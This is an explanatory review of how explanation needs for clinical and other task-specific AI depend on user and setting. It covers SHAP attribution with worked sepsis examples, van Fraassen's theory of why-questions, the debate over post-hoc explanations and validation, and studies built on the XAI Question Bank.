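# How Explanation Needs Depend on Task and Setting: Evidence from Clinical and Other Task-Specific AI

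## What AI explanations contain and what an explanation need is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, work with them or are affected by their decisions. An explanation may concern a single output or the whole system, and it can take the form of a chart, a sentence, a set of past cases or a page of documentation. People want different things from an explanation. A nurse with two minutes to respond to an alert has little use for a page about training data, but a hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system may want one. Much of the research on these differences comes from medicine.

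A clinical decision support system is software that gives health professionals patient-specific predictions, alerts or recommendations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han et al., 2025) traces such systems back to the late 1950s, when they ran on hand-written rules. Many now apply machine learning to the patient's electronic record. A typical use is early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works best when it starts early, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024).

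In April 2026 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared a sepsis-warning model from Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026). The model uses 115 items from the patient's record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the complaint that brought the patient in. When the predicted risk of sepsis within 24 hours is high enough, a "Sepsis Risk High" flag appears in the record. A clinician can open the flag to see a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed to it.

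In a validation study at four hospitals, the software flagged 185 of 233 septic patient visits (79.4%) within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Most of its 1,895 flags were false alarms, and just 11.7% fell within that 24-hour window, partly because only about 3% of the visits involved sepsis. Clinicians therefore have to judge whether each flag is correct, and the software offers the summary of factors to help them.

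### Kinds of explanation content

A designer could put several things on that screen besides a summary of factors. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, catalogs the content that researchers had tested on users.

Feature importance is a list of the inputs that affected a prediction, with the size and direction of each one's effect. For a sepsis flag, it might show that a high lactate level raised the predicted risk and a normal temperature lowered it. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.) The equivalent for images is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. One way to make such a map is to blank out patches of the image and record how the output changes. Grad-CAM, the dominant method in medical imaging, instead uses gradients inside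 the neural network. Researchers have used it to mark the regions of a chest X-ray that most influenced a COVID-19 prediction.

Rules take an if-then form, such as "if lactate is above one value and blood pressure is below another, the risk is high." Some simple models already consist of such rules. For a complex model, a separate method has to find rules that roughly match its behavior. Ma found fewer user studies of rules than of feature importance or examples.

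A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. An example is "With a systolic blood pressure of 110, this patient would not have triggered the flag." Ma gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved.

Example-based explanations show similar past cases and their outcomes. The software measures how close the current patient is to patients in its training data and displays the nearest ones. Ma describes the usual procedure as retrieving cases with the same label as the current prediction. If the model predicts sepsis, a clinician who sees only those cases would not see similar patients who turned out not to have it.

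Ma also counts uncertainty as explanation content because it helps users decide how far to rely on the model, even though a confidence figure gives no reason for the prediction. Facts about training data and performance, such as which inputs the model takes, whose records the developers trained it on and how often it is wrong, belong on the list for a similar reason. The 79.4% and 11.7% above are examples. Ma cautions that developers usually estimate accuracy on held-out data, and that accuracy on new cases may differ.

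These kinds of content differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation describes how the model works in general. Feature importance can be either, since a designer can show what drove one patient's flag or rank the inputs across all patients. Confusing the two leads to mistakes, because lactate may top the global ranking but have played no part in the flag on the screen. Similarly, the 11.7% is an average over all flags, and a particular flag may warrant much more or less confidence.

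Explanations also differ in where they come from. A clinician can follow a small scoring formula directly, so the formula itself serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after an opaque model has given its output. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explainable clinical systems, and over 80% of the studies used post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM and SHAP.

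### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among its input features using Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values answer the question of how players who win a prize together should split it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as the players and the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction as the prize. The result is a sum:

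f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for patient x, and φ₀ is the baseline, the average prediction before any information about the patient is included. M is the number of inputs, and each remaining φ is one input's contribution, which can be negative.

To find the contributions, one adds the inputs one at a time and notes how far each moves the prediction. The trouble is that the size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In symbols, the contribution of input i is

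φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

A hypothetical sepsis model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. The baseline risk is 8%. The model predicts a risk of 16% given the patient's lactate alone, 12% given blood pressure alone, and 24% given both.

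| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 16 − 8 = 8 points | 24 − 16 = 8 points |
| Blood pressure first | 24 − 12 = 12 points | 12 − 8 = 4 points |
| Average | 10 points | 6 points |

The sum is 8 + 10 + 6 = 24, as it should be. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this additive form, only the Shapley division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. The arithmetic is quick with two inputs, but 115 inputs form about 4 × 10³⁴ groups, so software estimates the values or exploits the structure of particular models.

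A clinician can learn from this result that both findings raised the predicted risk and that lactate contributed more. If she knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can also raise lactate, she has a reason to discount the warning.

But the attribution leaves out a lot, including causation. The 10 points do not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would cut their risk by 10 points. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood but left the infection alone would lower the model's prediction without making the patient any less ill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that most attributions describe associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Removing the lactate result from the model's inputs would also lower the prediction by 12 points, to 12%, rather than by 10, because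 the 10 is an average over the orders in which the inputs can be added.

The average also hides how the findings combine. Suppose a different model predicted 18% from lactate alone, 14% from blood pressure alone and 24% from both. The two effects add in that model, whereas in the original they reinforce each other by 4 points. SHAP gives 10 and 6 for both models, so a clinician could not use these values to tell the models apart.

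The SHAP result does not indicate whether to give antibiotics or fluids, repeat the test, or wait. It also does not show whether the model is reliable for this patient. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, SHAP would still divide up the resulting 24%. To judge reliability, the clinician needs other information, such as the model's record on similar patients.

The numbers also depend on choices that users seldom see. If the developer used intensive-care patients with an average predicted risk of 20% as the reference group, only 4 points would be left to divide among the inputs for the same patient and prediction. Developers must decide, too, how to fill in the inputs that are "not yet known." Sarpong and Commey note that the two standard ways agree only when the inputs are independent, but low blood pressure and high lactate tend to occur together. Different attribution methods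 disagree even more. In one experiment the survey cites, which compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Many clinicians also have difficulty reading SHAP plots.

### Explanation needs and related terms

An explanation need is what a particular user wants to know about an AI system or its output in order to do a particular task. The definition names a user and a task because experts have found it hard to define an explanation without them. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, surveyed 39 clinicians, AI developers and scholars of explanation in a two-round Delphi study, a method that collects expert opinion in successive questionnaires. Many participants struggled to rate definitions drawn from the literature, and their main criticism was that what counts as an explanation depends heavily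 on who needs it and why. Users may also want information that doesn't help their decisions, so it takes separate evidence to show that meeting a stated need helps.

The time a user has to review an explanation is part of the task. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency does not regulate decision support software as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The full text, which the consulting firm Innolitics transcribed as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), suggests that this review requires a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, a description of the data, and the patient-specific facts, including any that are missing or unexpected. The agency does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have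 time for such a review.

The agency worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which it expects to grow when action is urgent. Its guidance covers two errors: following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came. In research on explanations, "overreliance" means the first error. With the sepsis flag, it would mean treating a patient for sepsis because of a false alarm. A list of contributing factors might help the clinician catch the mistake, or it might make the false alarm more convincing.

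Two further terms describe the explanation itself. Actionability is the degree to which an explanation points to something the user can do. For example, a clinician can repeat a high lactate test that is eight hours old, but can do nothing about the patient's age, however much it contributed to the prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is a current problem for post-hoc methods because they replace the model with a simpler account. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which researchers changed attribution maps almost arbitrarily while barely changing the predictions. A faithful explanation can still be useless if the user can neither interpret it nor act on it.

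In co-design, intended users help decide what is built and revise successive versions. Researchers use it to identify explanation needs and to build something that meets them.

### From rule traces to opaque models

Medical software offered explanations well before machine learning became dominant. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antimicrobial drugs for patients with bacteremia or meningitis. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, so a doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion, or why it had asked for a particular fact, and see the relevant rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter of a 1984 book on MYCIN, that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Teach and Shortliffe's survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), found that physicians rated the ability to explain among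 the six most important features. MYCIN's explanations were faithful to its reasoning because they listed the rules it had used, but they gave no medical justification for those rules.

This arrangement did not work for models that learn from data, because a deep network contains no rules for a doctor to read. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, but Kyrimi and colleagues say it caught on after the US defense research agency DARPA funded a program called XAI in 2017, the year SHAP appeared. European data protection law, in force from 2018, added pressure to explain automated decisions. Most of the new work was on algorithms. Looking back in 2022, Ma found that successful applications were still scarce and suspected a gap between what designers meant an explanation to do and how end users received it. That gap is why researchers went back to asking users, as Teach and Shortliffe had done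 four decades earlier. Liao and colleagues published an early result of this work, the XAI Question Bank, in 2020.

### What each kind of study can show

Collections of users' questions show the range of things people want to know, but they are weak evidence of how often a question arises in practice or whether the answer would change what anyone does. A question that is common in a workshop may be rare on a night shift. Interviews reveal the reasons behind a request, but clinicians are usually describing a remembered or imagined situation and may behave differently when an alert arrives. In co-design, participants can change their minds after seeing a working version of what they asked for, so their final choices are better evidence than their first ones. Those choices still come from a small group, often at a single hospital.

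Studies of systems in use show which explanations people open, skip or misread. In some, participants think aloud as they work. Unless some users work without the explanation, these studies cannot separate its effect from that of the prediction or the rest of the screen. Separating these effects requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers assign people to different explanations, or to none, and compare their decisions.

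Experiments give up realism to achieve this. Gambetti and colleagues rank tests with real experts on real tasks above simplified tasks with laypeople, and both above simulations with no human participants. For medicine they recommend the first kind, which is the most realistic and expensive. The studies they reviewed typically had fewer than 25 clinicians, too few to detect modest effects. Explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, and often increased their mental effort. With a system like the sepsis flag, where most alerts are false, extra trust could just as easily make decisions worse.

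## The argument that an explanation answers a particular question

The experts surveyed by Kyrimi and colleagues had trouble defining an explanation without naming its audience, a problem with a long history in the philosophy of science. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and particular facts. On his view, the listener affects how an explanation is worded but not whether it counts as an explanation. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued instead that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different why-questions.

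Van Fraassen identified a why-question by three things. The topic is the fact the questioner wants explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason she is asking for. His example is a warped electrical conductor. Someone who asks why it is warped may be asking why this conductor is warped rather than another, or why it is warped rather than straight. She may want to know what led up to the warping, such as an operator's mistake, or which standing conditions made it possible, such as a strong magnetic field. Or she may want to know what purpose the bent shape serves in the power station.

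An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X the contrast class. Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is a reason of the requested kind. Sometimes no answer is possible because the question rests on a mistake, as when someone asks why Peter rather than Paul has a disease that both of them have.

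### Three questions about one sepsis alert

Suppose that the hypothetical sepsis model with two inputs, lactate and blood pressure, raises a flag when the predicted risk reaches 20%.

| Patient and time | Lactate | Blood pressure | Predicted risk | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 2 p.m. | High | Low | 24% | Yes |
| Patient B, 2 p.m. | High | Normal | 14% | No |
| Patient A, 1 p.m. | Normal | Low | 10% | No |

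A nurse with only one doctor to send wants to know why the software flagged patient A rather than patient B. Both patients have high lactate, so the answer is A's low blood pressure. The usual SHAP chart attributes 10 points to lactate and 6 to blood pressure, so a nurse who read only the top line would get the wrong answer.

A doctor who examined patient A at 1 p.m. wants to know why the flag appeared now rather than an hour ago. Blood pressure was already low then, but the lactate has changed since.

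SHAP can answer both questions if the developer replaces the average patient with the right comparison for each. With patient B as the baseline, blood pressure gets all 10 points between 14% and 24%, and lactate gets none. With patient A's own 1 p.m. record as the baseline, lactate gets all 14 points and blood pressure gets none. All three charts describe the same prediction correctly. If the screen shows only one without naming the comparison, the user has to guess which question it answers.

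A third question is why the patient has sepsis rather than another illness. Severe bleeding also lowers blood pressure and raises lactate. Suppose these two findings raise the patient's chance of sepsis from 8% to 24% and of bleeding from 4% to 12%. Both chances have tripled, so sepsis is still twice as likely as bleeding. Van Fraassen judged an answer partly by how far it favors the topic, here sepsis, over its alternatives, and by that standard the two findings do not answer this question. A fever or an infected wound might answer it, but the model does not use them.

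The third question also has a problem that the other two lack. For van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if what the questioner already accepts implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Most sepsis flags are false alarms, so a doctor who has just seen one does not yet know whether the patient has sepsis. She can ask why the software raised the flag, but not yet why the patient has sepsis, so a screen that lists "reasons for sepsis" presupposes a diagnosis that she has not confirmed.

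Van Fraassen also compared answers with each other, because a better answer can make another irrelevant. In his example, a university that admits women at a lower rate than men rejects Janet. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to the more selective ones. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex no longer helps to explain the rejection. The same can happen with a list of factors behind a sepsis flag. If the list includes the patient's ward, and patients there have a higher risk only because more of them have low blood pressure, a clinician who already knows the patient's blood pressure learns nothing more about the risk from the ward.

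### How people explain things to each other

Van Fraassen's argument concerns the logic of questions. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated from 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019, added evidence about behavior. Miller thought most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, so he reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about how people explain things to one another. His main conclusions were that why-questions are contrastive; that people select a few causes from many, often in a biased way; that explanation is social, and people fit it to the listener; and that causes matter more to people than probabilities do.

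A companion paper, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), repeats the philosopher Peter Lipton's observation that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one needs to know only what differs between the two cases. In the sepsis example, one can explain why the software flagged A and not B without mentioning lactate. With 115 inputs, most of which may be similar in both patients, the explanation can leave out much more.

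Miller drew on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that a good explanation must be relevant to the focus of the question. The social side of explanation also affects design. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) concludes that systems should be interactive, because a fixed display cannot answer follow-up questions.

Two of Miller's conclusions pose problems for designers. If people expect explanations to give causes, many will read "lactate, +10 points" as a cause, although SHAP describes an association. People also select explanations in a biased way, but that is no reason for software to do so. Miller accepted that his findings would not suit every application.

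### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turned the philosophical argument into a definition for medical AI. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for the purpose at hand. They tie understanding to inference because a person may have learned from a textbook that overheating damages computer parts and still be unable to work out why a computer has stopped. They suggest asking, before calling a system explainable, who the audience is, what its purpose is, which inferences that purpose requires, what information would support them, and who will supply it.

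In this definition, the purpose comes from whoever is discussing whether the system is explainable, and the audience need not care about it. The explanation an audience needs can therefore differ from the one it asks for. A doctor may have no interest in which patients the developers tested a model on, but her hospital can still argue that she ought to be able to judge whether the model suits her own patients.

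Nyrup and Robinson applied the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with impaired consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. The model is a linear formula with nine inputs from brain scans and clinical details, and it was 88% accurate on outside data that included patients from a second hospital. Its developers called it interpretable because the formula is simple and the inputs correspond to brain networks that neuroscientists already study.

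Nyrup and Robinson agree in the case of researchers who want to compare the results with earlier findings, but disagree in the case of a doctor who must decide whether to adopt the model at a hospital with different patients. The formula relies partly on activity in a brain network that depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect, and nobody knows whether these factors would make its predictions less accurate. If a blood test also predicts recovery, a doctor treating one patient has to know whether the test and the model detect the same biological process, because then the second result adds little to the first. Both doctors lack knowledge of the brain that no method for explaining the formula can supply.

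They also describe a deployed sepsis tool whose users did not care what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. The users did want to know which data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

### Cardiac arrest in emergency calls

In Copenhagen, software monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Every minute without chest compressions reduces the patient's chance of survival. Fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognize about 75% of those. In a retrospective study, the software alone detected more of them than dispatchers did, and sooner. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts recognized no more cardiac arrests than those who did not, because they rarely responded adequately to the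 alerts. The alerts included no reason or confidence level.

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) asked whether software that alerts dispatchers should explain its alerts. Drawing on four workshops with people from medicine, computer science and the social sciences, they considered the software with and without explanations. Without them, the developers would have to prove the system's performance in trials and make sure that it copes with every Danish dialect and accent, since a dispatcher cannot spot a wrong alert from the alert itself. This is circular, because the trial succeeds only if dispatchers trust the system before the trial has shown that they should. With explanations, the software might highlight the words that triggered the alert, and a dispatcher could quickly see whether they matter.

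They make the answer depend on five conditions:

- whether explanations are technically feasible for the model;
- whether anyone has validated the explanation method;
- the setting, above all how much time the user has;
- the role of the system in the decision;
- who the users are.

The Copenhagen model is a proprietary neural network, which limits the choice of explanation methods. Dispatchers have only seconds, but they seldom have to justify a decision to anyone else, whereas a doctor may have to pass an explanation on to a patient.

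Amann and colleagues give special weight to the role of the system. They doubt that software giving unexplained alerts counts as decision support, because a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey or ignore it. This seems too strong, because the protocol already tells dispatchers to ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. That question tests the alert directly, so highlighting words would have to improve on it to be useful. The second scenario was also never tested on dispatchers. They may have ignored the alerts because no reasons were given, but the many false alarms could also explain it.

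### Could a pleasing falsehood pass?

If the listener's purpose sets the standard, an explanation that pleases her but misrepresents the model might count as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts a similar objection that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised to van Fraassen in 1987. Because van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars at that moment. Requiring the answer to be true does not rule this out, since the stars really were in those positions.

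A defender of van Fraassen can reply that the relevance relation has to fit accepted background knowledge, which today includes no astral influence. The encyclopedia entry objects that an explanation would then count as scientific simply because it uses whatever scientists currently accept. That doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

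The case for context sensitivity in AI does not depend on the disputed part of the theory. As the entry also notes, traditional accounts can accept that people's interests determine which question they ask. The disputed claim is that interests also determine whether one thing explains another once the question is fixed. In the sepsis example, they do not. Once the nurse has asked why the software flagged A rather than B, the model's arithmetic makes low blood pressure the right answer, regardless of what she would like to hear.

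Nyrup and Robinson face the objection more directly, because their definition refers to purposes. They imagine that a model predicts that a coma patient will not recover, and that his relatives ask why. If the relatives believed in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story, true or not, an astrological explanation would be a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose and that doctors owe patients and families the truth, so one can openly criticize the choice of purpose.

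This reply works only if somebody does challenge the purpose. The developers of the coma model wrote that its interpretability would help "to reassure physicians and scientists", but a false explanation can also reassure people. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, a review of philosophical accounts of medical explanation, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations create misplaced confidence. They want evaluators to test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether users find it convincing. The principles of the US standards institute NIST, listed in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, similarly require both that the recipient understand an explanation and that it accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion.

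When users need an explanation to reason about a model, the explanation must be faithful to how the model works. If an explanation attributes a flag to lactate, a doctor may repeat the test and expect a normal result to clear the flag. If the flag was based on something else, it will stay and she will have wasted her time.

### Validation or explanation

A second objection is that current methods cannot deliver such explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that these methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is the more direct way to make a system trustworthy. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, opposed requiring explanations for opaque medical models because in practice these would be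 post-hoc. They argued that post-hoc explanations give users only a false impression of understanding.

Critics of post-hoc explanations make two main arguments. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. The other argument is that explaining an output does not justify it. A saliency map may correctly show which part of an X-ray influenced the output even when the output is wrong.

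Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and we still rely on them. An approximation can help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, which helps her decide how much weight to give the output. Some experiments have also found better decisions with explanations, though others have found worse ones. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it fails.

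The comparison with human experts is the weakest part of this defense. It shows that critics may be holding software to a higher standard, but not that the software's explanations help. The point about prediction is stronger and can be tested, though in some fields few researchers have tried. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found no study using SHAP or similar methods that had thoroughly validated the explanations with clinicians.

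Van Fraassen's approach removes part of the dispute, because the two sides are often answering different questions. Validation shows how often the software's flags are right, while an explanation shows why it raised a particular one. A doctor deciding whether to act needs the validation result first, since listing the factors behind a flag does not make a faulty model work. A faithful explanation can then help with the individual patient, for example when it cites high lactate and the doctor knows of a seizure that would account for it. Amann and colleagues also insist that explanations do not remove the need for clinical validation. The Copenhagen trial shows that even an accurate model may change nothing if its users do not act on it.

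A 2025 review of 34 publications, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time.

Mattioli and Pelillo ask more of explanations than Hatherley and colleagues do. They argue that doctors use several notions of cause, depending on the task. Emergency physicians look for immediate causes that they can change, while preventive medicine looks further back, to habits and genes. Feature importance may therefore be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or a mechanism. They cite as a promising example a pneumonia detector that alters a chest X-ray slightly until the diagnosis changes. The altered image shows what the model responds to, but not what would cure the patient. The developers also tested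 the system with participants who had no medical training.

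## Studies that collect the questions users ask about AI

If an explanation answers a question, researchers can find out what people need explained by collecting their questions. A nurse who has never heard of explanation methods such as SHAP can still ask why the software flagged one patient and not another, and a designer can then look for a method that answers her question.

In 2009, the computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected people's questions about context-aware applications, which use sensors to adapt to a person's situation, such as a phone that silences itself during meetings. They described such applications to people online and sorted the questions into types. People asked what information the application used (input) and what it could do (output). They also asked about its reasoning: why it did something, why it did not do something else, how it worked in general,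 and what it would do if the situation changed. Other questions were about how certain the application was and how people could control it. Lim and Dey later built a toolkit that automatically generated answers to eight types of question.

### The XAI Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, extended this approach to machine learning, but they started from the published explanation methods and asked which of users' questions these could answer. From survey papers, they listed methods for explaining opaque models and grouped them by what the user would see, such as a ranking of features, a set of rules or a similar case. They then matched each method to the questions it could answer, using Lim and Dey's categories of why, why not, how and what if.

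The methods could also address two questions that Lim and Dey had not listed: what would have to change, usually as little as possible, for the model to give a different output ("How to be that"), and how much could change without altering the output ("How to still be this"). Liao and colleagues then added three categories that call for a plain description instead of an explanation algorithm, covering the training data (which they called "input"), the output and the model's performance. Each of the resulting nine categories had a leading question and a few related ones.

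For each category, the table gives a hypothetical question about a sepsis flag and the kind of answer that Liao and colleagues matched to that category.

| Category | A clinician might ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did the developers train this on? | Description of the training data |
| Output | Does the flag mean sepsis now, or a risk of it within 24 hours? | Description of the output |
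| Performance | How many of these flags are false alarms? | Validation results |
| How | Which findings count most across all patients? | Global feature importance, or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did it flag this patient? | Local feature importance, or similar cases |
| Why not | Why did it not flag the patient in the next bed? | The features that would have changed the prediction |
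| What if | What would the risk be if the repeat lactate came back normal? | The prediction recalculated for the new value |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would clear the flag? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could the blood pressure recover with the flag still showing? | A rule that guarantees the current prediction |

Local feature importance displays, such as SHAP charts, and saliency maps are the most common displays in clinical research, but they address only the "why" question, one of nine categories in this scheme.

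Some categories are closely related. Ma notes that researchers often conflate contrastive explanations, which answer "why not", with counterfactual ones, which answer "how to be that". In the hypothetical model with two inputs, blood pressure answers both questions. The software did not flag patient B because her blood pressure was normal, and a fall in her blood pressure would trigger the flag. With 115 inputs the answers can differ, because many changes might trigger the flag, and the smallest of them need not involve whatever distinguishes her from another patient.

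### What designers at IBM reported

Liao and colleagues used the questions as prompts in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, whose job was to find out what users needed and agree with developers on what to build. Their products included a tool for choosing treatments, a medical imaging system, chatbots, and software for managing supply chains. Each designer picked a product and listed the questions its users would ask. The interviewer then showed them the categories on cards, one at a time, and asked whether users raised such questions. To save time, the researchers had put "why" and "why not" on one card and the three questions about changed inputs on another, which left six cards, plus a blank one for anything missing. If time allowed, the designers sorted the cards by priority.

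The transcripts contained 607 passages relevant to explainability and 170 user questions. Of these questions, 124 fitted the bank's categories and 46 did not. The researchers set aside 22 of the 46 because they applied only to a particular product, such as a request for the summary of an article. They grouped the other 24 into five new forms of question under the heading "others". Users wanted to know, for example, how the system would change over time, what a technical term meant and what other people's experience with the system had been. The nine categories covered 73% of all the questions, or 84% of those that could apply to AI products in general. These figures somewhat overstate the bank's coverage, because a question counted as fitting if it belonged to a category, even when the original list had no similar question. The researchers added such questions to the bank, which grew to about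 50.

The designers often ranked the "why" and "why not" card at the top, and such questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising output. They complained that the available methods explained why the model gave its output but not why it had failed to give the expected one. One designer had tried LIME, a method that lists feature contributions much as SHAP does, in a tool for managing sales inventory. The explanation for why an item of clothing would sell badly was that it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

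The card on changed inputs did not rank high, and only three of the 170 questions belonged to it. The performance card repeatedly ranked last or nearly last, which surprised the researchers. Many designers hesitated to show accuracy figures. They thought that lay users would struggle to interpret the figures, that accuracy on test data might differ from what users experienced, and that small differences in accuracy would not change anyone's behavior. They also dismissed confidence scores, reasoning that a user who sees 67% still does not know what to do.

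The low rank for performance is weak evidence that users do not care about it. Liao and colleagues report that product teams usually worry that people will trust a system too little, and some designers described explanations that had put users off by exposing flaws. Such teams have a reason not to show error rates, regardless of what users want. One designer also gave a medical case in which performance clearly matters. Doctors will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a tumor, so they need to know which kind of mistake the developers chose to reduce.

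From the designers' reasons for ranking a card high or low, Liao and colleagues identified five sources of variation.

- **Motivation.** A supply chain manager who sees that a shipment will be late needs the cause in order to act, because nothing can be done about a storm but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. Users of software that extracts information from clinic notes had a different purpose. They wanted to know how it worked so that they could write notes it would process correctly.
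- **Point of use.** Questions about training data and output tend to come up when people first adopt a system, and "why" questions when a result looks wrong.
- **Algorithm or data type.** Several designers of text products found that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not explain the system's errors.
- **Decision context.** The stakes, the time available and the complexity of the decision all matter. The designer of the imaging system said that every added explanation made the software fit less smoothly into doctors' work, which was what they cared about most.
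- **User type.** This covers knowledge of AI and of the subject, attitude to AI, and role. People with a background in AI or responsibility for quality control were more likely to ask how the whole model worked.

Liao and colleagues offered the factors as things to look for when studying a particular product. They did not estimate the size or direction of each factor's effect.

The designer of the treatment tool doubted that doctors want to see the system's reasoning. The designer said doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with "everything that happens around that decision". The team had therefore made the software imitate a doctor searching the medical literature. It found a paper, checked that its patients resembled the current one, and pointed to the sentences for or against the treatment. In that case, the best answer to "why" was evidence about the treatment, which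 feature importance does not provide.

All these results are secondhand, since the designers were reporting what they believed users wanted. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study cannot give a complete account of users' needs. They also acknowledge that the designers all worked for the same company, though they came from different product lines and seven US locations. The designers' products mostly supported high-stakes tasks, where demand for explanation may be unusually strong.

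A list derived from existing methods might also have steered the designers toward questions that those methods can answer. The researchers chose the list to find out where the methods fell short, and to limit steering, they asked for questions before showing any cards. This probably worked, as more than a quarter of the questions fell outside the list. But it could not correct for users' unfamiliarity with some types of explanation. Few commercial products let users test changed inputs in 2020, and Liao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's requests change once they know a type of explanation exists. The count of three questions out of 170 may therefore reflect what users had seen more than what would help them.

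### Questions from people using a system

By May 2023 more than 400 publications had cited the question bank, but few had used it to study users. Its creators had used it in a 2021 design project for hospital software, and *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) had used it to survey users of a bird identification app. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) wanted to test whether the bank covered the questions people have while they work.

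In the spring of 2022, the researchers recorded 12 art historians using imgs.ai, software that searches museum collections for visually similar images. Each participant thought aloud while spending about 25 minutes on a search for their own research. The researchers did not prompt them to say what they wanted explained, so the questions arose from the task. Three researchers then independently coded the transcripts against all 49 questions in the bank, marked anything that did not fit, and met after each of four rounds to settle their differences. They kept a new question only if it could apply to other AI systems.

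Eleven new questions remained. Four were about the output: where an image came from, what range of material the software could return, how much of it there was, and why certain images appeared before the user had done anything. Two were about the interface, such as what a particular button did, and two were about the effects of settings the user could adjust. Participants also wanted to know how updates had affected the system, whether it learned from their use of it, and who was responsible for it. The question about responsibility came up often.

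A doctor, for example, might want to know whether the sepsis software monitors patients on every ward, whether last month's update changed the threshold, and whom to call when a flag is clearly wrong. Neither SHAP nor any other method in the 2020 list would provide this information.

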